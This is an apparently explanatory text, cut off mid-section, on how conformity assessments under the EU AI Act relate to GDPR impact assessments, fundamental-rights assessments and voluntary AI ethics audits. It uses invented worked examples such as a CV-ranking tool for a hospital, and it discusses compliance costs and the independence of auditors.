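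Suppose the instructions give an error rate of 8% for well-qualified women and 7% for well-qualified men, measured mostly on applicants under 40 for office jobs. The council is hiring care workers, many of them over 50. It can start from these figures but shouldn't rely on them alone, because they don't describe its applicants. Before relying on the tool, it could run it on past applications and compare the rankings with its recruiters' judgements. This test would also use personal data, so the DPIA has to cover it.

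The quality of this information depends on the provider's tests. If the provider never measured errors by age, the instructions can't include those results, and the council may leave them out of both of its assessments. Article 13 doesn't entitle deployers to the full technical documentation, so a careful buyer would ask for test results by group before signing the contract.

The council has more to find out if it uses an AI agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules that apply to an agent depend on where it operates, what external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. For a recruitment agent, they cite both the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The agent's maker may have documented every tool the agent can use, but only the council knows whether anyone reads the agent's rejection emails before they are sent.

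### Testing for bias with sensitive data

The AI Act and the GDPR conflict most directly over bias. Testing whether a tool discriminates usually requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but the GDPR prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among these characteristics, so it is easier to test for bias by sex or age.

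Suppose the provider tests the CV tool on 1,000 well-qualified applicants, 100 of whom belong to an ethnic minority:

| Group | Applicants | Ranked too low | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 72 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A provider without data on ethnic origin sees only the last row. Guessing ethnicity from names wouldn't avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice also treats data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic as sensitive.

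The new Article 4a of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar rule in Article 10(5). The European Parliament and Council attached these conditions, which apply on top of the GDPR's own:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use technically and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes);
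- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first; and
- its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

The first condition means trying less intrusive tests. Without using any real person's data, the provider could write pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and see whether the tool ranks them differently. But if the tool penalises schools or career paths that are common among the minority, this test won't reveal it, because both CVs in each pair list the same school and career path. The provider then has a good argument for using real data.

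Article 4a extends the option of using sensitive data to check for bias to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators give the example of tools that score applications for public permits. The council could therefore test the CV tool on its own applicants, though the article doesn't oblige it to. Providers of high-risk systems, by contrast, must examine their data for bias. The legislators wanted them to be able to use sensitive data for this before the high-risk requirements take effect.

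Roccia reports that Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, said "the balance isn't quite right yet". The conditions on access and deletion may cause problems. An authority that investigates the CV tool in 2029 may want to repeat the bias test from 2027, but by then the provider should have deleted the data. The provider can keep the results, but the authority would have to take them largely on trust. A provider that retrains its tool every month also has to decide when it has finished correcting the bias, since the next version could bring it back. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would also exclude a notified body, even though Annex VII gives it access to the test data. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and the joint guidelines would be a good place to address it.

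### Can anyone certify that a product respects rights?

Fazlioglu describes the AI Act as a product-safety law with a concern for individual rights built in, whereas the GDPR protects rights directly. Some lawyers doubt that a product-safety approach can protect rights at all. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Whether a limit is proportionate depends on the circumstances, which a provider can't know when it signs the declaration of conformity.

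The football cameras show the force of this. Suppose a notified body has confirmed that they recognise 90% of banned supporters and wrongly match one in every 1,000 other spectators. The club uses them at two matches, each with 40,000 people:

| | Local derby | Charity match |
|---|---|---|
| Banned supporters who try to enter | 20 | 1 |
| Banned supporters recognised, on average | 18 | 0.9 |
| Other spectators wrongly matched | About 40 | About 40 |

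The cameras, the certificate and the number of people wrongly stopped are the same at both matches. At the derby, the club stops roughly two innocent people for each banned supporter it catches, and it might persuade a court that this is justified if the banned supporters are violent. At the charity match, it stops more than 40 innocent people and scans everybody else's face to catch one banned supporter. No test of the cameras could reveal this difference, because it depends on who comes to the match.

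Defenders of the AI Act can reply that conformity assessment excludes systems that nobody could use acceptably and supplies the facts that impact assessments need to judge the rest. The club can weigh the harm only because somebody has measured the false matches. If the cameras wrongly matched one spectator in 100, the club would stop about 400 innocent people at each game, and a notified body could reasonably refuse the certificate without knowing anything about the fixtures. Requirements on logging and human oversight also help a spectator challenge a mistake afterwards.

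The reply convincingly describes how the laws should fit together, and it agrees with the critics' main point that a CE mark doesn't establish that a use respects people's rights. It also depends on someone properly assessing whether the use does. The club doesn't need a FRIA, and even a FRIA wouldn't expressly require it to justify the cameras. The club itself therefore assesses whether the cameras are proportionate at the charity match, in a DPIA it doesn't have to publish.

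## How does conformity assessment differ from an AI ethics assessment?

An AI ethics assessment is based on principles such as fairness, and assessors can ask whether a system should be built at all, who benefits from it, and whether its makers consulted the people it affects. The AI Act doesn't require a conformity assessment to cover any of these questions. But an organisation that does badly in an ethics assessment can usually go ahead with the system anyway, because nobody outside the organisation has the power to refuse approval.

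### The EU expert group's questionnaire

In June 2018, the European Commission brought together 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to form the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published ethics guidelines with a draft list of questions in April 2019. More than 350 stakeholders helped test the draft, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page. The group then shortened the list and separated legal obligations from recommendations, according to its website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

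The final version is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published by the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2020. Its questions cover seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

A company or public body answers the questions itself, for a system it is developing, buying or already using. The group recommends a mixed team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. Some questions are factual, such as whether staff can stop the system safely, while others call for judgement, such as whether the system could cause workers to lose skills or users to become emotionally attached to it.

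An ethics assessor may ask whether the developers consulted the communities affected, such as elderly people, about how to define fairness. The choice of definition can reverse the verdict. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply for jobs, 20 of the older and 40 of the younger applicants are well qualified, and a CV-screening tool recommends exactly those 60 people. The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because it makes no errors in either group. It is unfair if fairness means recommending the same share of each group, because it recommends 20% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones. A conformity assessor can question the provider's choice of test, but Article 10 doesn't require the provider to consult older applicants about it.

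ALTAI has no pass mark. Organisations may drop questions or add their own "as they see fit", so two companies can both use ALTAI but answer different questions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. The organisation decides what, if anything, to do about bad answers.

The 2020 list is still the current one. The group's term ended in June 2020, according to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, so it can no longer update the questions. The questions about emotional attachment have become more relevant as chatbots have spread, but a company that builds on a general-purpose model would have to add its own questions about that model's supplier.

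### An audit against a company's own principles

An ethics-based audit can cover a whole organisation. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed one at the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

In November 2020, AstraZeneca published principles stating that its use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. In late 2021 it hired a large professional services firm to assess how far the company had adopted them. The auditors examined the company's overall governance, then studied selected AI projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read samples of documents, but did not examine source code, data sets or model outputs, and one employee wondered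 what the audit had to do with AI.

The company first had to decide what the principles applied to. They covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis. The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to help find projects to examine. A manager could presumably have kept quiet about an awkward project. It would be harder for the company behind the football cameras to leave out a system, because its application to a notified body must list every AI system that its quality management system covers.

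The auditors also had trouble with systems that AstraZeneca had bought. When they asked about one system's training data, an employee reported trying and failing to get access to it. A notified body that needs such data can demand it and refuse a certificate if it isn't provided.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. At an assumed €60 an hour, that comes to €120,000, or five to seven times the Commission's estimate of €16,800 to €23,000 for certifying one system under the AI Act. The comparison gives only a rough idea, because critics consider the official estimate too low and the audit covered a company with 76,000 employees. Still, it suggests that an ethics audit may not be cheap even without technical tests.

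The findings went to decision-makers inside the company, who could choose whether to act on them. EY, a professional services firm, describes a more concrete result in *How a global biopharma became a leader in ethical AI*. Its auditors found that an unnamed drug company did not always follow its own principles when managing the risks of individual projects, and the company then set minimum requirements for teams working with AI. EY has an interest in reporting successes, but this is at least the kind of change an audit should produce.

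The approaching audit at AstraZeneca prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles. It also led business areas to develop procedures to show that they followed the principles. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether the AI systems behaved any better as a result. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which he and Floridi disclose as a possible source of bias.

AstraZeneca has since made AI governance part of its data governance. Business leaders decide which projects go ahead, with central guidance on risk. The company's chief data officer, Brian Dummann, said in CDO Magazine's *Should AI Governance Stand on Its Own?* (2025) that "no central group" makes these decisions. The leaders who decide know the projects, but they also want them to succeed.

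### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. This assessment is partly an ethics assessment and partly a check on legal and policy risks. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments and the federal police have been among its users.

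The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about precautions. The department responsible for the system fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and the department's percentage of that maximum determines one of four impact levels. The consequences below come from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

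| Level | Score | Outside experts to consult | Final decision on each case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

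At levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials. The amendment is therefore unlikely to have relaxed the approvals.

A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it in level III. With 61 points for precautions, it stays in level III, but one more point would let the department reduce the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. The deputy head would then no longer have to approve the software, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision on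 each claim.

Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67, or 87%, and claim the full deduction. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This sensibly denies credit for precautions nobody can confirm, but it also gives unknown risks the lowest score, which can make a system appear safer than it is.

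A system with a high score faces stricter conditions but does not fail. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments wanted to know what bar they had to meet, but nobody had developed one (testimony on openparliament.ca).

The directive is binding within the government, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments and individuals that ignore it. Unlike most organisations that carry out ethics assessments, departments must also publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance, which suggests that officials still had doubts about it.

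### Should the system exist at all?

The original Canadian questionnaire barely covered why a department wanted to automate a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists this among the directive's problems, and the government added questions about it in April 2023. A department must now explain its reasons and describe the expected benefits to its clients and to itself. The explanation is public, but a weak one doesn't stop the project.

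The AI Act doesn't require a provider to show that a system's intended purpose is worth pursuing. Suppose a company sells software that predicts which employees are likely to resign, so that managers can avoid spending money on training them. The provider could document the software properly, test it for bias, and give managers a way to override it. In a conformity assessment, accurate predictions would count in the software's favour. An ethics assessor who asked who benefits might conclude that accuracy makes the software worse, because more employees who are thinking of leaving would lose their training. Article 9 requires the provider to consider risks to employees' rights, but missing a training course may not breach any of those rights.

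Ethics assessors don't always use this freedom. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack robust stakeholder involvement, measurement of success and external reporting. AstraZeneca's audit fits this pattern, because its auditors relied on the company's staff and documents and reported to its managers.

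Conformity and ethics assessments differ less in how fixed their criteria are than in who can overrule the organisation's own reading of them. AstraZeneca's promise to treat people "fairly and equitably" is vague, and so is the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. But if the CV tool's provider sets too low a standard for accuracy, a market surveillance authority can disagree and order the provider to correct the tool. AstraZeneca's auditors could have told the company that its standard for fairness was too low, but they could not have ordered it to change anything.

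### From principles to Articles 9 to 15

The AI Act grew partly out of the expert group's work. Ferrario notes that it takes the 2019 guidelines into account, alongside other policy documents. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. These subjects reappeared in the 2021 proposal and then in the final law. Comparing the group's seven requirements with Articles 9 to 15 shows what survived:

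| Expert group's requirement | Closest match in Articles 9 to 15 | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Emotional attachment and addictive design |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Few |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 | Privacy in general, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 | Explanations for the people affected |
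| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 | Consultation on what counts as fair |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Energy use, jobs and democracy |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11 and 12 | Redress for people harmed |

Some of the omissions appear elsewhere in the Act, often in a weaker form. The expert group asks whether an organisation informed and consulted workers and their representatives before introducing a system, but Article 26(7) only requires employers to inform them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Environmental impact and stakeholder participation are mostly left to the voluntary codes of conduct that Article 95 encourages.

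The questions that carried over into the law became much stronger requirements. The expert group asks whether the developers put "adequate logging practices" in place, whereas Article 12 made automatic logging a condition of passing the conformity assessment.

Legislators probably left out some ethics requirements because they would have been hard to enforce. An assessor can check before release whether a system keeps logs, but can hardly check whether a CV tool will be good for democracy. This doesn't explain all the omissions, though. An assessor could easily verify that a provider had asked disabled people to try its tool and had recorded their comments, so legislators could have required that.

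The AI Act went further than the guidelines in one respect, by banning several practices outright. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had dropped the idea under pressure from industry representatives, and called the result "ethics washing". His examples included social scoring, which the Act later banned, and autonomous weapons, which it did not ban because it doesn't apply to military AI.

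### capAI, a bridge built before the law was finished

In March 2022, Floridi, Mökander and colleagues published capAI, a procedure meant to let companies assess legal conformity and ethics together. It covers five stages of a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At the design stage, the company states the values that should govern the system. At later stages, it checks whether its data, tests and monitoring are consistent with them.

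The procedure produces up to three documents. An internal review protocol records the checks and who is responsible for them. A summary datasheet contains the information for the EU database. An optional scorecard describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and the public. For the CV tool, the protocol might contain the test for employment gaps, and the scorecard might state that the company values equal opportunity. Readers of the scorecard could then ask for the test behind that statement, which they can't do with most corporate principles.

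capAI was based on the Commission's proposal of April 2021, more than three years before the AI Act entered into force. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, no fundamental-rights impact assessment, and no exemption for listed systems that pose little risk. A company that followed capAI without changes would therefore miss parts of the present law. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that it does not explain in detail how product law determines the choice of procedure, which the maker of the tumour software would need to know. The basic idea of recording a value, the test for it and the person responsible in one place doesn't depend on the old draft, and companies could still use it alongside the technical documentation.

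### Does voluntary ethics give companies cover?

Critics often make Metzinger's charge against companies too. A company that assesses its own ethics chooses the principles, the projects, the auditor and the audience. It can then point to its principles when politicians propose binding rules. Mökander and Floridi list a stronger brand among the benefits AstraZeneca expected from adopting its principles. Those principles were public, but the audit results were for internal use, so the company could gain credit for its promises without revealing how well it kept them.

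Mökander and Floridi reply that most AI systems are not high-risk and will never undergo a conformity assessment, and that a legal use of AI can still be wrong. AstraZeneca, for example, uses AI to search for new drugs, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. If the company's data represent some groups of patients poorly, its drugs may suit those patients less well, and an ethics audit might be the only assessment that covers this.

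The reply justifies doing ethics assessments, but not keeping the results secret or using them to argue against regulation. A company can answer much of the charge by publishing what its auditors found and what it changed. Canada requires its government departments to publish their results, but a company has more trade secrets to protect and competitors who could benefit from reading about its failures.

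Certification can also make voluntary ethics easier to check. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs a scheme called CertifAIEd, in which authorised assessors judge AI products against criteria on transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. The company being assessed doesn't write the criteria and can fail, so the scheme resembles a conformity assessment more closely than ALTAI does. But a company that fails can still sell its product, and the mark doesn't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. An employer choosing a CV tool might reasonably prefer one with the CertifAIEd mark, but from December 2027 it will still need to look for the CE mark.

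## How do the assessments fit together for one system?

A public hospital gets about 1,000 applications a year for nursing posts and wants help deciding whom to interview. It buys a CV-ranking tool from a small company, which starts designing it in early 2027 and releases it in January 2028, just after the AI Act's duties for listed uses begin. The company and the hospital each have assessments to make. One test result, a gap between younger and older applicants, matters in all of them. The figures are invented.

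### Design and testing, 2027

The company starts risk management when it starts the design. In the risk file, its developers list what could go wrong, including that a tool trained on past hiring decisions may undervalue older nurses. Before testing, the company sets two limits. In each age group, the tool may rank no more than 10% of well-qualified applicants too low, and the two groups' rates may differ by no more than three percentage points.

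An early version recommends 30% of applicants under 50 but only 18% of those aged 50 or over. The developers find that it is more likely to recommend applicants with recent diplomas, so they remove the diploma dates and retrain it. Because they are using real people's applications, the company probably needs its own DPIA.

In October 2027 the company tests the final version on 1,000 past applications from several hospitals. Experienced recruiters have read them all and marked the applicants they consider well qualified.

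| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Well-qualified, according to the recruiters | 175 | 80 |
| Well-qualified but ranked too low | 14 (8%) | 8 (10%) |
| Recommended for interview | 180 (30%) | 84 (21%) |

The tool recommends older applicants at 0.70 times the rate of younger ones (21% ÷ 30%). If it favoured neither group, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one test in 600. The size of the gap is less certain, since the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.88.

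### Conformity assessment, December 2027

The company itself assesses the tool, under internal control. It checks the test result against the limits it declared, and the tool passes with error rates of 8% and 10%. The AI Act prescribes neither error rates nor selection ratios as the measure, and the same tool would have failed if the company had instead declared a minimum selection ratio of 0.80, a common American rule of thumb.

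The company still has to address the 0.70, because Annex IV requires it to document how it measured potentially discriminatory effects. It explains that the recruiters considered 29% of the younger applicants well-qualified but only 20% of the older ones, so most of the gap follows from their judgement. That is a reasonable defence if the recruiters judged fairly. If they marked older nurses down, the tool has copied their mistake, and the error rates can't reveal it. The 10% is also uncertain, because eight errors among 80 people are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 19%.

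The company records the gap in the risk file as a remaining risk. It judges the risk acceptable under its own criteria and adds an instruction for recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked applications. It then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool.

### Purchase, spring 2028

No law requires the hospital to do an ethics assessment, but its management asks the ethics committee for one before signing the contract. The committee considers whether the hospital should rank nurses by how closely they resemble people it hired before. It talks to older nurses, who point out that a CV lists courses but doesn't show who stays calm with a frightened patient.

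The committee could find a ratio of 0.70 unacceptable even if it is lawful, or object to the ranking at any ratio. It recommends in a short report that recruiters use the ranking to decide which applications to read first, but not to reject anyone. Management may ignore this recommendation.

### Before first use, summer 2028

The hospital's DPIA covers whether it needs the tool and whether it may lawfully process applications this way. If recruiters read only the 264 recommended applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 736 people. The GDPR allows decisions based solely on automated processing only in a few situations, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can be such a decision when someone else relies heavily on it.

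The hospital also has to consider equality law. Under the EU's rules on equal treatment in employment, a neutral practice that puts older people at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The company's 10% limit doesn't settle whether the hospital meets that test. At five minutes each, reading the 736 low-ranked applications would take a recruiter about 61 hours a year, and a hospital would struggle to convince a court that it could not spare the time.

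The hospital must also complete a FRIA because it is a public body. In it, the hospital describes who could suffer harm (including the 316 older applicants whom the tool doesn't recommend), how recruiters oversee the ranking, and how applicants can complain. The hospital copies what it can from the DPIA and notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

As part of its preparation, the hospital must tell applicants and workers' representatives about the tool and give the recruiters who oversee it the necessary training. Since the 2026 amendment, it must also support the AI literacy of staff who use AI, a weaker duty than the original one, which was to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

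### The first two years of use

The hospital starts using the tool in September 2028. Each year, recruiters read a random sample of 200 low-ranked applications. The company's test suggests they should find about six well-qualified people. In the first year they find five, but in the second they find 14, ten of them aged 50 or over.

The hospital reports this to the company, which must investigate under its monitoring plan and update its risk file. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk to fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to stop using the tool and also inform the market surveillance authority. The hospital must also review its DPIA and update the FRIA, because both relied on the earlier figures. If the company establishes that the tool probably led to unlawful discrimination, it must report a serious incident.

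That same autumn, the company offers an update that also scores cover letters. This is a substantial modification, so the company has to repeat the conformity assessment before releasing it. The hospital also has to review its DPIA before installing the update, because cover letters often mention illness or family life, which the first DPIA didn't cover.

### The five assessments compared

| | Conformity | Risk management | Privacy (DPIA) | Fundamental rights (FRIA) | Ethics |
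|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool meet the legal requirements? | What could go wrong, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Is this use of personal data necessary and proportionate? | Whom could this use harm, and what will the hospital do about it? | Should anyone rank applicants this way? |
| Object | The tool and the company's quality management | The tool's hazards | The hospital's processing of applications | The hospital's use of the tool | The tool, its purpose and its effects |
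| Timing | Before release and after a substantial modification | From design until the end of use | Before processing, with reviews | Before first use, with updates | At any time, ideally before purchase |
| Responsible party | Company | Company | Hospital | Hospital | Whoever chooses to do it |
| Outside check | None before release; authorities may check later | As part of the conformity assessment | Data protection authority, if a high risk remains | Authority receives the results but doesn't approve them | None, unless someone commissions it |
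| Legal force | Binding | Binding under Article 9 | Binding under the GDPR | Binding on public bodies and some others | Voluntary |
| Result | Declaration and CE mark | Risk file | DPIA report | FRIA | Recommendation |

### What the hospital and the company can reuse

The hospital can reuse the company's system description, error rates, list of hazards and known limitations in both of its own assessments. The company can also reuse evidence from its privacy work in the conformity file. Buscemi and colleagues draw on GDPR records and impact-assessment practices for checks on data governance, transparency and record-keeping, so the company's DPIA for its training data can support its claims under Article 10.

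A test result is worth reusing only if it describes the same version of the tool, similar applicants and a similar cut-off. The ratio of 0.70 comes from a test in which the tool recommended about a quarter of applicants, so it is weak evidence about an employer that interviews one in ten, or one hiring surgeons. The raw data are harder to reuse than the results, because applicants who gave their CVs to one hospital did not agree to let another study them.

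The conclusions of one assessment don't carry over to another. When the company calls the remaining risk acceptable, it applies its own criteria to customers in general, so the hospital still has to judge whether the gap is justified for its own posts. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues found in their 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the Commission, that AI risks depend heavily on context and specific use.

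An ethics committee should be just as careful with legal findings. Buscemi and colleagues group many of the Act's duties under the seven ethics principles of the EU's expert group, but only to organise them. Meeting every duty under "fairness" does not show that a company's tool is fair.

### A conforming tool that the hospital should not use

Suppose the hospital can interview only 100 people instead of 264. Under the instructions, employers can choose their own cut-off but should test it first, so the hospital runs the tool on last year's 1,000 applications. The top 100 include 78 of the 600 younger applicants (13%) and 22 of the 400 older ones (5.5%). The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 0.42.

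The hospital finds nothing in the job that explains the difference, and its recruiters could read all 1,000 applications in 83 hours, so it should not let the tool choose the 100. The conformity assessment may still be sound, because the company tested what it said it would test and warned buyers about other cut-offs. An authority might ask whether the company should have foreseen stricter cut-offs, but the hospital doesn't need to wait for the answer.

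### An acceptable use of a tool that does not conform

Another company offers a tool that reads only the applications recruiters have already rejected and suggests which ones deserve a second look. In the hospital's trial, it finds nine good nurses the recruiters had missed, and its suggestions favour neither age group. The DPIA and FRIA raise no serious problems, and the ethics committee likes the tool.

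But the company paid contractors to label its training data and kept no record of the instructions they followed. It can't complete the technical documentation, so the tool fails the conformity assessment. The exemption for systems that only check human work doesn't apply, because the tool profiles applicants.

The hospital should wait, even though its own assessments were favourable. If it counts as a public authority, as a public hospital probably does, Article 26(8) also forbids it to use a high-risk system that isn't in the EU database. Once the company has relabelled the data and retrained the tool, the hospital can keep most of its analysis but has to repeat the trial.

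### What compliance costs

One cost figure is €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes it to the European Commission but names no document, so readers can't check its assumptions. According to Mills, the figure applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and other systems cost more. The CV tool is in the more expensive group.

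Other estimates are easier to trace, and several come from a study by Renda and colleagues, who worked out how much time each new requirement would take. The average cost was about €30,000 a year per AI product, or 17% of investment, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, explains in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies only to a company that doesn't yet meet any of the requirements. A new quality management system costs extra.

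| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About €8,000 per system | Documentation and information only | Commission's 2021 impact assessment |
| About €30,000 a year per product | The main requirements, starting from nothing | Renda and colleagues |
| €193,000–€330,000, then €71,400 a year | A new quality management system | Renda and colleagues |
| Up to €319,000, then up to €150,000 a year | A smaller company developing a high-risk system | Industry statement citing the Commission |
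| €600,000 at the start | The same, with certification and staff | Industry statement citing a 2025 study |

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* used the CEPS study to reach a much higher total. CEPS objects that he seems to have applied the 17% to all AI investment, although it expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk. Correcting that alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3 billion. CEPS was defending its own work, but the objection is right. Mueller's other figure, up to €400,000 for a smaller company with one high-risk system, is more plausible. It roughly matches the highest estimate for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year, a cost that a start-up might face.

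The Commission left the cost of that system out of its impact assessment. Its staff said most AI companies already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That claim is plausible for makers of medical devices, but less so for a small company selling recruitment software. The simplified rules for smaller companies should now reduce the cost, though nobody knows by how much.

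The two highest estimates appear in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), in which associations of technology companies asked for lighter rules. The €600,000 figure comes from a study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel and includes more than €200,000 for external certification, which the CV tool doesn't need.

Even where a notified body is required, €200,000 looks high for a simple system. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list the certification group issued while still seeking designation, lists €2,390 a day for auditing the quality management system and €4,356 a day for examining the documentation, data and models. Five days of each, plus the application fee of €6,535 and the lowest annual fee of €2,720, would cost about €43,000 in the first year, before any discount for small companies. The total would reach €200,000 if examining the documentation,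 data and models took about 41 days instead of five.

Late standards could raise all these costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that compliance and verification would cost 34% more without harmonised standards, based on a survey of companies that had pledged to prepare for the Act early. But the average is 34% only if the 40% of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57%.

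A pessimistic estimate of the CV company's costs over five years is about €837,000. This consists of €330,000 for the new quality management system and about €101,400 a year for maintaining it and meeting the other requirements. The total works out to about €1,700 per customer per year with 100 customers, or about €16,700 with ten.

A small company that skips the work risks a fine, but the stronger deterrent is that an authority can take its only product off the market. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for smaller companies the Act applies whichever is lower. With a turnover of €2 million, the CV company would risk a fine of at most €60,000. That is far less than the cost of complying, so the company might be tempted to skip the work if the fine were the only penalty.

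The hospital has to decide whether the tool is worth its share of these costs. Not having to read 736 applications saves the hospital about €2,450 a year at the Commission's rate of €40 an hour. If the company has only ten customers and passes on the full cost of compliance, the hospital would pay nearly seven times that, not counting the software or the time its staff spend on the DPIA and FRIA.

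## How reliable are assessments made or paid for by the provider?

A hospital that buys a CV tool relies on a declaration signed by the company that profits from the sale. For most listed uses, nobody outside the company checks that declaration before release. Where a notified body takes part, the provider usually chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired by the providers they assess.

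Even an honest assessor can reach a result that favours the provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an independent auditor may feel that future work, or continued access to a company's models, depends on favourable findings. An engineer who assesses her own employer's tool has more to lose than an outside auditor, who risks losing one client.

No provider has yet had to complete the AI Act's procedures, so nobody knows how often they go wrong. The most useful evidence comes from assessments of factories in India, hiring software in New York and breast implants made in France.

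### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost an estimated 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

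Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
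- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The remaining factories went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers secretly repeated readings at some of these factories too. The results for particles in boiler smoke show what had been happening:

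| Share of readings just below the legal limit | Factory hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

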